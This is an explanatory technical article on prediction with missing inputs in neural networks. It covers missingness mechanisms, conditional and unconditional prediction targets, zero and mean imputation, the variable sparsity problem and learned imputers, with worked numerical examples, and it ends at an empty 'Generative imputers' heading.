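# Prediction with Missing Inputs: Imputation, Mask-Aware Neural Networks and Their Trade-Offs

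## What it means to predict when inputs are missing

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training sets the weights so that the function turns a list of inputs into a good guess at some outcome. For example, it might estimate the probability of a disease from a patient's age, blood pressure and lab results. The standard theory assumes that the list is complete, but real cases often have missing inputs. A doctor may want a prediction for a patient who never had the blood test, a bank may want one for an applicant who skipped a question, or a sensor may have failed.

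Statisticians have worked on missing data for half a century, mostly to estimate quantities such as an average income or the effect of a drug. Predicting the outcome of one new, incomplete case is a different task, and some of the rules for estimation don't apply to it.

### Inputs, masks and patterns

The inputs are X = (X1, …, Xd) and the outcome is Y. Each case also has a mask M, a vector of d zeros and ones in which 1 marks a missing input. In an example from Josse, Chen and colleagues (2019), *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, the complete vector is (1.1, 2.3, −3.1, 8, 5.27) and the mask is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), so the model receives (1.1, NA, −3.1, 8, NA), where NA means "not available". Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, also use 1 for missing but remark that the reverse is more common, so anyone combining formulas from different papers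 has to check which coding each one uses.

Each value of the mask is a missingness pattern, and d inputs allow 2^d of them. Two inputs give four patterns (both present, only the first missing, only the second missing, both missing), and twenty give more than a million. Mercaldo and Blume point out that most patterns never occur in practice. Some of those that do may have only a few cases.

A neural network can't accept a blank as input, because its first layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products, and a missing value (NA) can't be multiplied. Software usually stores a blank as a special "not a number" code, and any sum containing that code is also not a number, so one blank can make the whole output unusable. Leaving the term out of the sum doesn't solve the problem, because it has the same effect as entering zero. Training has the same difficulty, since it computes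 how a small change in each weight would change the error. Josse and colleagues describe the input space as half discrete, because each entry is either a real number or a symbol that lies at no particular distance from any number. Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, handle blanks better because they can treat "missing" as one more answer.

The problem depends largely on whether inputs are missing only when the model is used or also in its training data. A hospital might fit a model to a research cohort in which every patient had every test, then use it in an emergency department where many patients haven't had them all. The model may estimate E[Y | X], the expected outcome given all the inputs, very well, but its training data contain no examples of missing inputs. When the training data also have gaps, developers can use them to learn which outcomes followed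 when a given input was absent.

### The best possible prediction

If the penalty for a wrong guess is its squared error, the rule with the lowest expected penalty is

E[Y | X_obs, M],

the average outcome among all cases that share the same observed values X_obs and the same mask M. This is the Bayes predictor, and no method can beat it on average. The formula looks like a single function, but the length of X_obs changes with the mask, so Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, treat it as 2^d different functions, one per pattern. They also proved that filling in the blanks first and predicting afterwards can reach this optimum, given a flexible enough predictor and unlimited data.

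Suppose two inputs, X1 and X2, each have a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and their correlation is 0.8. The outcome is their sum, Y = X1 + X2. X2 is sometimes missing, purely by chance. A new case has x1 = 2 and X2 missing.

A model trained on complete data has learned to add two inputs, X1 and X2. If x1 = 2 and X2 is missing, replacing X2 with zero, which is also its training mean, gives a prediction of 2. But the inputs are correlated. Among cases with x1 = 2, X2 averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the best prediction is 2 + 1.6 = 3.6. For any x1, the Bayes predictor with X2 missing is 1.8 · x1.

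Given x1, X2 still varies around 0.8 · x1 with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The observed data cannot reduce that variation, so 0.36 is the lowest possible mean squared error over the cases with X2 missing. The zero-filled model's error is always X2 itself, so its mean squared error is the variance of X2, which is 1.0. The excess error grows as x1 moves away from 0. The two rules agree near x1 = 0, but at x1 = 2 the zero-filled model has an expected squared error of 0.36 + 1.6² = 2.92.

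Filling the blank with 1.6 instead of zero would have entirely fixed the complete-data model's predictions. Le Morvan and colleagues show that this works because the function is linear, and that it fails for most curved functions.

### Why values go missing

In the example, X2 is missing by chance. In real data, values tend to be missing for a reason, and the usual way of classifying missing values goes back to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin.

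Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the probability of a missingness pattern does not depend on the values: P(M = m | X) = P(M = m). The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries ran out. *Marformer* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that under MCAR some inputs may still go missing more often than others, and gaps may come in clusters, as long as neither depends on the values.

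Data are missing at random (MAR) when the pattern of missing values can depend only on observed values: P(M = m | X) = P(M = m | X_obs). Josse and colleagues imagine a survey in which everybody states their age and older people are less willing to state their income. Among people of the same age, those who answer and those who don't have the same distribution of incomes, so the reported incomes can be used to estimate the missing ones. A doctor who orders tests one at a time also produces MAR data if each decision depends only on results already in the record.

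In the remaining case, missing not at random (MNAR), the pattern depends on the unseen values themselves. In the survey, this happens if rich people withhold their incomes. Among people of the same age, those who answer then have different incomes from those who don't. The survey data alone can't show how large this difference is, or whether it exists, because that would require the withheld incomes.

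These definitions can mislead when applied to the inputs alone, because they leave out the outcome. In another of Josse and colleagues' examples, X1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and a coin flip decides whether it goes missing. Judged by the inputs alone, the missingness is completely random. But on average, the outcome equals X1 when X1 is observed and three times X1 when it is missing. The best prediction when X1 is missing is therefore 1.5, while a rule that ignores the mask would predict the overall average, 1. No method of filling in X1 will fix this unless the model also receives the mask.

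### Why prediction needs fewer assumptions

Suppose researchers want to estimate the coefficient that links income to health in a population. If the rich withhold their incomes, the remaining records misrepresent that population. The standard remedies are maximum likelihood and multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and pools the results. Both rely on MAR, and under MNAR they generally give a biased coefficient. *Adaptive Optimization for Prediction with Missing Data* (2024) observes that practitioners often treat prediction as the same problem, and so adopt the MAR assumption along with these methods.

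*Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) uses a crude method to show why prediction can require fewer assumptions about why values are missing than describing a population does. The method discards every training row with a missing value and fits a model to the rest. That model may misrepresent how X relates to Y in the whole population. But it is the right model for new cases that are themselves complete, whatever caused the gaps, because those cases have passed through the same selection as the training rows.

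Mercaldo and Blume extend this to every pattern. They fit a separate model for each one, using only the rows with that pattern, and call these models pattern submodels. The overall expected loss is the sum, over all patterns m, of P(M = m) times the expected loss within pattern m, so minimizing the loss within each pattern minimizes the total. This holds regardless of why the values are missing. However, each pattern needs enough rows to fit its model, a requirement that is hard to meet when there are many inputs.

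### Two different targets

So MAR seems essential in one literature and dispensable in the other. Catoire and colleagues' explanation is that the methods often aim at different quantities. Missingness-unconditional prediction uses only the observed values:

P(Y | X_obs).

Missingness-conditional prediction also treats the mask as evidence:

P(Y | X_obs, M).

One example is a patient with a suspected severe brain injury. Whether the patient takes anticoagulants is relevant to the risk, but the injury may leave them unable to say. In that case, the missing answer is itself a sign of higher risk.

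In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have the injury. Half of the injured patients can't report their medication, compared with 5% of the other 800. That leaves 140 patients with a blank, 100 of whom are injured. For a patient with a blank, the unconditional prediction is the overall injury rate, 20%, while the conditional prediction is 100 out of 140, or 71%.

The mask also matters for patients who answer. Suppose 20 of the 100 injured patients who answer take anticoagulants, as do 76 of the 760 uninjured patients who answer. The conditional risk for someone who reports taking them is 20 out of 96 (21%). The unconditional risk is the risk among all takers, including the silent ones, and the records don't show how many of the 140 silent patients are takers. It could be as low as 20 out of 136 (15%) if all 40 uninjured silent patients take the drug and none of the injured ones do.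 It could be as high as 120 out of 196 (61%) if all 100 injured silent patients take it and none of the uninjured ones do.

In general, conditional prediction needs no assumptions about the missingness mechanism because every training row carries its own mask, so a developer can group the rows by pattern and look at their outcomes. The unconditional target averages over all patterns, including those that hide the relevant value. No row shows the hidden value together with the outcome, so estimating this target requires some assumption. MAR is enough, but Catoire and colleagues prove that a weaker condition suffices when the training outcomes are recorded. Missingness may depend on the outcome, provided that, given the outcome and the observed inputs, it doesn't depend on the missing values. In this example, the condition would mean that injured patients who don't answer take anticoagulants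 at the same 20% rate as injured patients who do, and uninjured patients who don't answer take them at the same 10% rate as uninjured patients who do. There would then be 120 takers, 40 of them injured, and the unconditional risk would be 33%.

Singh and colleagues, who built a network that predicts missing values themselves, draw the same distinction and connect the two targets through Bayes' theorem. Written for an outcome Y, the relation is

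P(Y | X_obs, M) ∝ P(Y | X_obs) · P(M | Y, X_obs).

For the patient with a blank, the prior odds of injury are 1 to 4. A blank is ten times as likely with an injury as without one (50% against 5%), so the odds become 10 to 4, or 71% again. In their setting, the conditional target is the hard one because the outcome is the missing input itself. No row with that input missing records its true value, so under MNAR the last factor can't be learned from the data. Conditional prediction of a brain injury is feasible because a scan eventually shows who had one.

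Singh and colleagues also find that MAR is a stronger assumption than they need when they predict one missing value at a time. Suppose we toss two fair coins and hide both results whenever they match. Seeing that both are missing reveals that the coins match, which violates MAR, but each coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so a prediction for a single coin can ignore the mask.

### The distinction in simulated and real data

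Catoire and colleagues simulated two continuous inputs and a continuous outcome, with values missing from only one input, under five missingness mechanisms. For each mechanism, they raised the share of missing values from 0 to 70% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, drawing 1,000 training and 1,000 test cases at each step. The methods that used the mask were pattern submodels and versions of multiple imputation and maximum likelihood that took mask entries as extra inputs, called missing indicators. Plain multiple imputation and plain maximum likelihood did not use the mask.

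| What the gaps depend on | Do the two best predictions agree? | Error of methods using the mask | Error of plain imputation and likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MCAR) | Yes | Near the shared optimum | Near the shared optimum |
| The observed input (MAR) | Yes | Near the shared optimum | Near the shared optimum |
| The missing value | Only for complete cases | Near the conditional optimum | Near neither optimum |
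| The missing value and the outcome | No | Near the conditional optimum | Near neither optimum |
| The outcome | No | Near the conditional optimum | Near the unconditional optimum |

Wherever the two optima differed, the conditional one had the lower error, as it must because it uses more information. In the third and fourth rows, the plain methods departed from the unconditional optimum because of the complete cases, but they stayed close to it where the input was missing. The anticoagulant example showed the same asymmetry. These results confirm the theory under favorable conditions, with linear models, one unreliable input, and the same missingness mechanism in training and testing.

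The real data in the same paper are messier and cover 678 patients admitted to a Bordeaux trauma centre after high-energy accidents, 147 of whom had severe injuries. The record of whether the patient needed oxygen was missing for 33% of the severely injured and 14% of the rest. Among patients with that record missing, 40% were severely injured, against 18% of those whose record was filled in, so the missing value is itself highly informative. This pattern runs against one natural guess, which Catoire and colleagues mention, that staff skip the oxygen measurement in patients who look well.

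The comparison of models on these patients is weak evidence for any method. Catoire and colleagues scored the models by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. Pattern submodels scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with missing indicators 0.299. The last score is surprising because that method had matched pattern submodels in the simulation. Catoire and colleagues suspect that the model needed interaction terms between the inputs and the indicators. But forecasting the overall rate of 21.7% for every patient would score about 0.170, which is better than both imputation models and only slightly worse than pattern submodels. Splitting by pattern also worked poorly for rare patterns. Pattern submodels did worse than plain multiple imputation in each of the four rarest patterns, which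 had 38 patients between them.

A model that relies on the mask also needs values to keep going missing for the same reasons. If the Bordeaux staff began to record oxygen needs for every patient, a missing value would no longer suggest a severe injury. In *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024) call such a change after deployment a missingness shift. The possibility of such a shift is the main reason a developer might choose the unconditional target, even though it is less accurate.

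## Filling the gap with zero or the average

Constant imputation replaces every missing value of an input with one fixed value, usually zero or the input's training mean. It needs no second model and takes almost no computing time. Statisticians have long warned against it because it distorts the data. In the running example, X1 and X2 are standard normal with correlation 0.8. Suppose half of the X2 values are missing and are all filled with the mean, 0. The variance of X2 drops from 1 to 0.5, and its correlation with X1 drops from 0.8 to 0.57, so estimates of either quantity from the filled table are wrong. The distortion matters less for prediction, because a model trained on the filled table can learn to allow for it. How well it does this depends on the model, the number of inputs and the amount of data.

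### The output moves with the number of blanks

Each unit in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs. A missing input filled with zero adds nothing to this sum, which changes the sum's size. For example, a unit with ten inputs that average 1 and have weights of 0.1 has an average output of 10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1.0 when all ten are present. If five are missing and set to zero, the average output drops to 0.5, even though the case itself is the same.

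Yi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?*, named this the variable sparsity problem. Their Theorem 1 covers a network of L layers that only multiplies and adds. Layer i receives n_(i−1) values and has independent random weights with mean w_i. The inputs have mean μ, and each one is observed with the same probability q, regardless of its value. The expected output is then

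E[output] = (n_0 · w_1) × (n_1 · w_2) × … × (n_(L−1) · w_L) × μ × q.

The output is proportional to q, the share of inputs observed. (q is the mean of the paper's mask, which uses 1 for observed inputs.) Real networks also apply a nonlinear function after each layer. For common choices such as ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, Yi and colleagues could prove only that the expected output stays above a bound that depends on q. Because a change in the bound doesn't prove a change in the output, they also measured the output.

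Yi and colleagues took trained models, picked a test case at random, hid varying numbers of its inputs and recorded the predictions. The predicted film rating, risk of dying in hospital and gene activity all rose with the number of known inputs, although the average outcome in the data hardly varied with that number. They saw the same trend in other test cases. One case's prediction should change as information arrives, but predictions shouldn't rise in case after case. The trend appeared even before training, so the networks had not learned it from the data.

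Their remedy, Sparsity Normalization, multiplies each case's inputs by K divided by the number of inputs observed in that case, where K is the average number observed per case in the training data. If K is 8, a complete case in the ten-input example has its inputs multiplied by 0.8, and a case with five observed has them multiplied by 1.6. Both cases then give an average output of 0.8.

Yi and colleagues tested the remedy on MovieLens, a set of film ratings in which most users have rated only a few films. On the version with 10 million ratings, the remedy cut the typical error of the AutoRec network from 0.886 to 0.846 rating points when the input was a user's ratings, and from 0.781 to 0.771 when the input was a film's ratings. They also predicted five diseases from the records of about 300,000 people in South Korea's national health insurance. Each score below is an AUROC, the probability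 that a model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it.

| Disease | Zero | Training mean | Zero with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.706 | 0.705 | 0.711 |
| Fatty liver | 0.675 | 0.677 | 0.691 |
| Hypertension | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.810 |
| Heart failure | 0.783 | 0.784 | 0.791 |
| Diabetes | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.928 |

Rescaling scored best of twelve methods on all five tasks, but it beat the runner-up by only 0.001 to 0.010. Another method divided the inputs of every case by the same number, the average share observed, and did slightly worse than plain zero filling. So the gain came from adjusting for the number of missing inputs in each case. Rescaling did not improve predictions of deaths in intensive care (0.815 with it, 0.818 without), and on ten small public datasets the methods were hard to tell apart. The disease networks had only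 two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

Yi and colleagues argue that a patient's estimated risk should not depend on how many tests they had. That is reasonable if the number of tests is unrelated to the outcome. But if doctors order more tests for sicker patients, the number helps predict the outcome, and a missingness-conditional prediction should use it.

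### When zero is the mean

Developers usually rescale inputs before training, and the method determines what a zero means. Standardization subtracts the training mean from each input and divides by the standard deviation. The mean becomes 0, so filling with zero is the same as filling with the mean. Min-max scaling maps the lowest training value to 0 and the highest to 1, so filling with zero treats a missing blood pressure as the lowest in the training data. Yi and colleagues used min-max scaling for the disease tasks.

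Standardizing the inputs makes μ equal 0 in Theorem 1, so the expected output no longer depends on the number of missing inputs. The intensive-care inputs were standardized, but the predicted risk of death still rose with the number of tests. Nonlinear layers are one possible reason. If the ten-input unit has independent standard normal inputs and a ReLU, its sum averages 0 however many inputs are missing, but varies less when more are missing. Because ReLU sets negative sums to 0, this smaller variation lowers the average output, from 0.126 with ten inputs to 0.089 with five.

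The disease results also cast doubt on the explanation. Mean filling keeps the average input the same however many values are missing, so by Theorem 1 it should have removed the problem there too. But it scored no better than zero filling, so some of the benefit of rescaling must come from something else.

### Why a constant can be enough

In the first section, a model trained on complete data did badly when X2 was filled with zero. Training on filled data helps, even with a simple model. Suppose again that half of the X2 values are missing by chance and that Y = X1 + X2. The complete-data model has a mean squared error of 0.5 over all cases. The best linear model for the zero-filled data is about 1.59 · x1 + 0.53 · x2, and its error is 0.26. It gives x1 more weight to compensate when X2 is missing, but this makes its predictions for complete cases worse. The lowest possible error is 0.18,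 which only a model that can treat complete and incomplete cases differently can reach.

Le Morvan and colleagues proved how far this goes. Let Φ be the rule that fills the blanks and g the function that predicts from the filled inputs. Their Theorem 3.1 states that for almost all smooth rules Φ, the best g satisfies

g(Φ(X_obs, M)) = E[Y | X_obs, M]

with probability one. This is the exact form of the result mentioned in the first section, that impute-then-predict can match the Bayes predictor. The theorem assumes continuous inputs but makes no assumption about why values are missing, and any number of inputs may have gaps. In an earlier and narrower result, Josse and colleagues had shown that filling with a constant works when only one input can be missing and the gaps are MAR.

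The proof works because the position of a filled case shows which inputs were missing. With two inputs, complete cases are spread over a plane. Filling in 0 puts a case on the line x2 = 0 if X2 is missing, on the line x1 = 0 if X1 is missing, and at the point (0, 0) if both are missing. With three inputs, cases with one blank land on planes, cases with two blanks on lines, and cases with three blanks on a single point. A complete case almost never lands on any of these, because a continuous input takes any particular value with probability zero.

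Le Morvan and colleagues use this to build g one pattern at a time, starting with the pattern in which everything is missing and ending with complete cases. On each pattern's surface, they set g equal to the best prediction for that pattern, except where the surface crosses one they have already dealt with. The crossings have fewer dimensions than the surface, so a case falls on one with probability zero, and g's values there don't affect the error.

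In the first section's simple example, X1 was between 0 and 1 and hidden by a coin flip, and the best prediction when it was missing was 1.5. A model needs the mask to make that prediction, but not as a separate input. Filling the blanks with −1 is enough, since no observed X1 has that value. A flexible model trained on the filled data can learn to predict 1.5 whenever X1 is −1.

"Almost all" is meant here in a topological sense, which is roughly that an arbitrarily small change to a failing rule is enough to make it work. It doesn't mean that a randomly chosen rule works with probability one. Le Morvan and colleagues give an example of failure with two inputs, in which a missing X2 is filled with a · x1 and a missing X1 with x2 / a. Cases missing X1 and cases missing X2 then lie on the same line, so the model can't distinguish them. Conditional-mean imputation avoids this in the running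 example because it fills X2 with 0.8 · x1 and X1 with 0.8 · x2, which gives two lines that cross only at the origin. Constants are always safe when the inputs are continuous, because two different missingness patterns fix different sets of inputs.

### Categories need their own code

For categories the argument breaks down, because many real cases can share the filled value. Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet, in *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data*, worked out what happens when one input can be missing. At the filled value, a flexible learner predicts a weighted average of the outcome among cases that were missing and the outcome among cases that really had that value. The weight on the missing cases is

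α = η / (η + p),

where η is the probability that the input is missing and p is the probability that it is observed and equals the filled value, both given the other inputs. The prediction is optimal only if α = 1 or the two groups have the same average outcome. For a continuous input p is 0, so α is 1.

Suppose we ask 1,000 patients whether they smoke, and 500 say no, 300 say yes and 200 leave the question blank. A common practice is to fill in the mode, the most frequent answer, which here is "no". Then η = 0.2, p = 0.5 and α = 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If 40% of the patients who left the question blank have a disease and 5% of those who said no have it, the model predicts 15% for everyone recorded as "no". More data won't fix this, because the filled table no longer shows who left the question blank, but making "missing" its own category will.

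Bertsimas and colleagues compared the two options across several kinds of model. On fully simulated data, filling in the mode lowered accuracy (R² or AUROC) by 0.07 to 0.13 on average. With real inputs and real gaps but simulated outcomes, the loss was about 0.03. When the outcomes were also real, they found no significant difference. In theory the mode is certain to do worse, but on ordinary datasets the difference may be too small to notice.

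They sum up their advice as "crude is good". A plausible filled value is hard to tell apart from a real one, while an odd value shows that something was missing. Statisticians, by contrast, usually want imputed values to be plausible.

### The price is a jump

Le Morvan and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a best function exists, but that function may be hard to learn. Suppose the only input, X, is standard normal and missing by chance, and Y = X². When X is missing, the best prediction is the average of X², which is 1. If the developer fills blanks with zero, the best function must return 1 at exactly zero, but 0.0001 for an observed X of 0.01. It therefore follows the curve x² everywhere except at zero, where it jumps to 1.

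A neural network with ReLU or similar activation functions is continuous, so its output can't jump. If it learns x², it predicts 0 for every missing value, and its mean squared error on those cases is 3, while the minimum is 2. It can do better by adding a narrow spike at zero. A spike of height 1 that reaches 0.1 to either side adds only about 0.027 to the squared error on the observed cases. Narrowing it to 0.01 reduces that to 0.0027, but the network then needs a slope of 100, and only about 0.8% of observed cases are close enough to zero to help it learn where the spike should end.

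With one input this is manageable. With d inputs there are 2^d patterns of missing values, and the network needs a separate correction along the surface of each one. These corrections are needed even when Y is a linear function of the inputs. In the running example with Y = X1 + X2 and zero filling, the best prediction at x1 = 2 is close to 2 when x2 is observed near zero, but 3.6 when x2 is missing. If missing indicators are added, the network doesn't have to fit this jump, because the indicators distinguish a real zero from a filled one.

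A different constant can also remove the jump. In the example with Y = X², filling blanks with 1 instead of 0 makes the plain curve x² correct everywhere, since 1² = 1. But 1 is neither zero nor the mean, and finding it requires knowing how the input affects the outcome.

### Would the average for this patient do better?

Filling in the average given the other inputs is an obvious improvement, but it can still give the wrong prediction. In the running setup, when x1 = 2 and X2 is missing, the conditional mean of X2 is 1.6. If Y = X2², putting that mean into the true complete-data function gives 1.6² = 2.56. The right answer is the average of X2² among such cases, which is the squared mean plus the variance, 2.56 + 0.36 = 2.92.

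The error comes from curvature. X2 may turn out higher or lower than 1.6, and on an upward-curving function the high values add more than the low values take away. Le Morvan and colleagues turned this into a bound. If the second derivative of the complete-data function with respect to the missing input always lies between h and H, and the input's variance given the observed data is v, then

½ · h · v ≤ best prediction − prediction from the conditional mean ≤ ½ · H · v.

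With several missing inputs, matrices of second derivatives and covariances replace these numbers. For X2² the second derivative is always 2, so both sides equal ½ × 2 × 0.36 = 0.36, the gap in the example. They also bounded the extra mean squared error. With X2 missing, that bound is ¼ × (2 × 0.36)² = 0.36² ≈ 0.13. The gap is small if the function is nearly linear or the other inputs predict the missing one accurately. It is zero for linear functions, which is why filling in the conditional mean worked perfectly in the first section.

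Retraining on data filled with conditional means doesn't fully solve the problem either. The best prediction is about 2.56 for complete cases near (2, 1.6), but 2.92 for cases with X2 missing that are filled in as exactly (2, 1.6). Le Morvan and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. If complete cases occur everywhere and the complete-data function isn't already optimal on the filled data, no continuous function is, because the only continuous function that is right for the complete cases is the complete-data function itself.

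Zero filling turns a blank at x1 = 2 into (2, 0), where the prediction should be near 0 for complete cases but 2.92 for the blank. Filling in the conditional mean instead shrinks this jump from 2.92 to 0.36.

Another option is to keep the complete-data function and choose the filled value that gives the best prediction from x1. For Y = X2², that value is √(0.64 · x1² + 0.36), or 1.71 at x1 = 2. But for some functions, the filled value cannot change smoothly with x1. Le Morvan and colleagues give the example Y = X2³ − 3 · X2, where X2 equals X1 plus noise with a variance above 1. As x2 increases, this function rises to 2 at x2 = −1, falls to −2 at x2 = 1 and then rises again. The best prediction from x1 alone always rises as x1 increases. If the filled value moved smoothly from very low to very high, it would pass −1 and then 1, and the prediction would fall from 2 to −2 on the way, so the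 filled value has to jump. Because of such cases, Le Morvan and colleagues suggest training the imputer and the predictor together.

They tested these ideas in simulations with 50 inputs, half of the values missing and 100,000 training cases. They knew the true distribution, so they could compute exact conditional means. Filling the gaps with these means and applying the true function gave nearly optimal predictions, except when the function changed abruptly and the inputs were weakly correlated, which fits the bound. A network retrained on the same filled data came close to the optimum every time, even though no continuous function can reach it exactly. So a small jump may do little harm to accuracy in practice. With real data, a developer has to estimate the conditional means, which adds error.

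### Many inputs that overlap

Much of the difficulty disappears when many inputs carry the same information. *Naive imputation implicitly regularizes high-dimensional linear models* (Ayme, Boyer and colleagues, 2023) starts with an extreme case in which all d inputs are copies of X1, the outcome is X1 itself, and each copy is missing with probability one half. If X1 has a mean square of 1, a linear model that uses only the first copy has a mean squared error of 0.5 after zero filling. A model that gives every copy a weight of 2/d has an error of 1/d, which is 0.1 with ten copies and 0.01 with a hundred.

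The remaining error is the variable sparsity problem again. The prediction is X1 times the number of observed copies, divided by d/2. It is correct when half of the copies are present, and the error grows as the number moves away from half. Dividing by the actual number of observed copies, as Yi and colleagues do, would give X1 exactly unless every copy was missing.

Zero filling thus favors models that spread their weight over many inputs. Ayme and colleagues showed that this is a form of ridge regression, a standard method that adds a penalty for large weights. Suppose all inputs have a mean square of 1 and are observed independently with probability q. For a linear model with weights θ,

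error on zero-filled data = error of weights q · θ on complete data + q · (1 − q) · ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the example with copies, the weights of 2/d become 1/d after multiplying by q. They add up to 1, so the first term is zero. The second term is ¼ × d × (2/d)² = 1/d, as before.

The same result applies to more realistic data, in which d inputs are combinations of r underlying factors. If the factors are equally strong and half of the values are missing, the error added by missing values and zero filling is at most r/d of the variance that the inputs explain, or 5% with 5 factors and 100 inputs. Ayme and colleagues also found that this added error is small compared with the error from learning the weights once d is much larger than the square root of the number of training cases (100 for 10,000 cases). In their simulations with 500 cases, predicting each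 missing value from the other inputs was more accurate, but zero filling stayed competitive and took far less computation.

In *Random features models*, Ayme, Boyer and colleagues (2024) then asked what happens with fewer inputs. In their model, p hidden factors determine the outcome, and each input is a random mixture of them. The table below shows the results of their formulas for 100 factors, with 80% of the values observed. Losses are shares of the outcome variance that the factors explain.

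| Number of inputs | Loss from missing values, even with the best method | Extra loss from zero filling with a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | At most 0.2% |
| 50 | 10% | At most 6.7% |
| 400 | Almost none | 5.9% to 29% |
| 4,000 | Almost none | 0.6% to 3.1% |

With 10 inputs, zero filling is nearly as good as any other method, because the inputs are almost uncorrelated and the observed ones are little help in predicting the missing ones. With thousands, the observed inputs compensate for the missing ones. Zero filling falls short between these extremes, where the inputs are related enough for a better method to exploit but too few to make the gaps harmless. Ayme and colleagues recommend methods built to handle missing values in this range, when the number of inputs is close to but below the number of factors. Even with many inputs, the extra loss from zero filling shrinks only in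 proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of inputs, while the loss of the best method shrinks exponentially.

When there are many overlapping inputs, neither paper's result requires filling with the mean. Both papers study linear models, and their error rates assume that values are missing completely at random. The 2024 paper also shows that the loss goes to zero as inputs are added under some MNAR mechanisms, but it doesn't show how quickly.

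### Limited data and ordinary models

Bertsimas and colleagues show how much results can change when data are limited or the learner is too simple for the theorem to apply. They compared mean filling with MICE, a method that repeatedly predicts each missing input from the others. In one simulation, the outcome was nonlinear, extreme values were missing, and 40% of entries were blank. MICE was more accurate with a linear model at every sample size, and more data did not eliminate the difference. Mean filling was more accurate with a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

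This fits the proof. A decision tree can isolate the filled value with a couple of cuts, so it can use a constant as a code for "missing". A linear model can't do this, and it benefits more from a realistic value. In the simulations, MICE did better than mean filling when few values were missing and worse when many were, probably because it then has too little data to learn from. On datasets with real outcomes, the average difference between the two methods was not significant.

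Neural networks are flexible enough in principle, but they have to approximate the jumps. *In Defense of Zero Imputation for Tabular Deep Learning* (Van Ness and Udell, 2023) found that, on real data, ordinary networks with zero filling still predicted as well as more elaborate networks that learn to impute and predict together. In Le Morvan and colleagues' simulations, however, joint training did best.

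The choice of constant can also affect which kind of model performs better. Larionov (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Missing Value Handling on Boosted Trees*, used insurance claims data in which many gaps were informative. Under some ways of handling the gaps, a carefully tuned simple network matched CatBoost, a popular tree-based method, at its default settings. When the gaps were filled with a number below the lowest observed value, CatBoost did substantially better than the tuned networks and had the best accuracy overall. A tree can separate such a number from all the observed values with a single split.

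## Predicting the missing values, and how much this improves the final prediction

Filling a gap with a constant ignores the rest of the record. If a patient's weight is missing but their height and waist size are known, a regression can estimate the weight far better than the overall average can. A model that estimates missing inputs from the known ones is called a learned imputer. The developer fits it to the inputs, uses it to fill the gaps in the training table, and then trains the outcome model on the completed table.

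Researchers have put a lot of work into making imputers more accurate. But Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2025), in *Imputation for Prediction*, point out that most of these studies never checked whether the final predictions improved. In their own benchmark, more accurate imputation usually improved predictions only slightly.

### From a covariance matrix to a filled value

The running example filled X2 with 0.8 · x1. This is a special case of a general formula. When the inputs have a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution, the conditional mean of the missing ones is

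E[X_mis | x_obs] = μ_mis + Σ_mis,obs · Σ_obs,obs⁻¹ · (x_obs − μ_obs).

Here μ stands for means, Σ_obs,obs holds the variances and covariances of the observed inputs, and Σ_mis,obs holds the covariances between missing and observed inputs. In the running example, both means are 0, the variance of X1 is 1 and the covariance is 0.8, so when x1 = 2 the predicted value of the missing input is 0 + 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6.

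When several inputs are observed, the inverse matrix keeps the formula from counting their shared information twice. Suppose a third standard normal input, X3, has a correlation of 0.5 with X2 and 0.4 with X1. If only X2 is missing, the formula fills it in with 0.71 · x1 + 0.21 · x3. Both weights are smaller than the correlations with X2, 0.8 and 0.5, because X1 and X3 share some information. If X1 is missing too, the same covariance matrix gives 0.5 · x3 for X2, and it can be used in this way for all 2^d patterns of missing inputs.

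In practice the developer has to estimate the means and covariances from a table with gaps. Le Morvan and Varoquaux calculate each covariance from the rows where both inputs are present. If the inputs aren't normally distributed, the formula still gives a straight-line estimate, which can be poor where the true relationship is curved.

### Chained regressions and random forests

Another approach is to fit a separate regression for each input. The regression for X2 uses X1 and X3, but X3 may be missing as well. Chained regressions deal with this by starting from a crude guess and improving it in rounds. Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, describe the usual procedure:

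1. Fill every blank with its column's mean.
2. Pick an incomplete column and fit a regression that predicts it from all the others, using only the rows where that column was observed.
3. Replace the column's filled values with the regression's predictions.
4. Do the same for the next column, and keep cycling until the filled values barely change.

Suppose x1 = 2 and both X2 and X3 are missing. With unlimited data, the regressions would predict X2 as 0.71 · x1 + 0.21 · x3 and X3 as 0.5 · x2. If both missing values start at zero, the first round gives 1.43 for X2 and 0.71 for X3, the second gives 1.58 and 0.79, and the third gives 1.60 and 0.80. These last values are the conditional means given x1 alone, which the matrix formula also gives.

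The imputer missForest replaces the regressions with random forests, which can fit curves and interactions. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *missForestPredict*, adapted it for prediction. Each tree learns from a random sample of the rows and is tested on the roughly 37% left out. The procedure stops when this test error, averaged over columns, no longer falls. Albu and colleagues express the error relative to that of mean filling, so 1 is no better than using the mean and 0 is perfect.

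### Generative imputers

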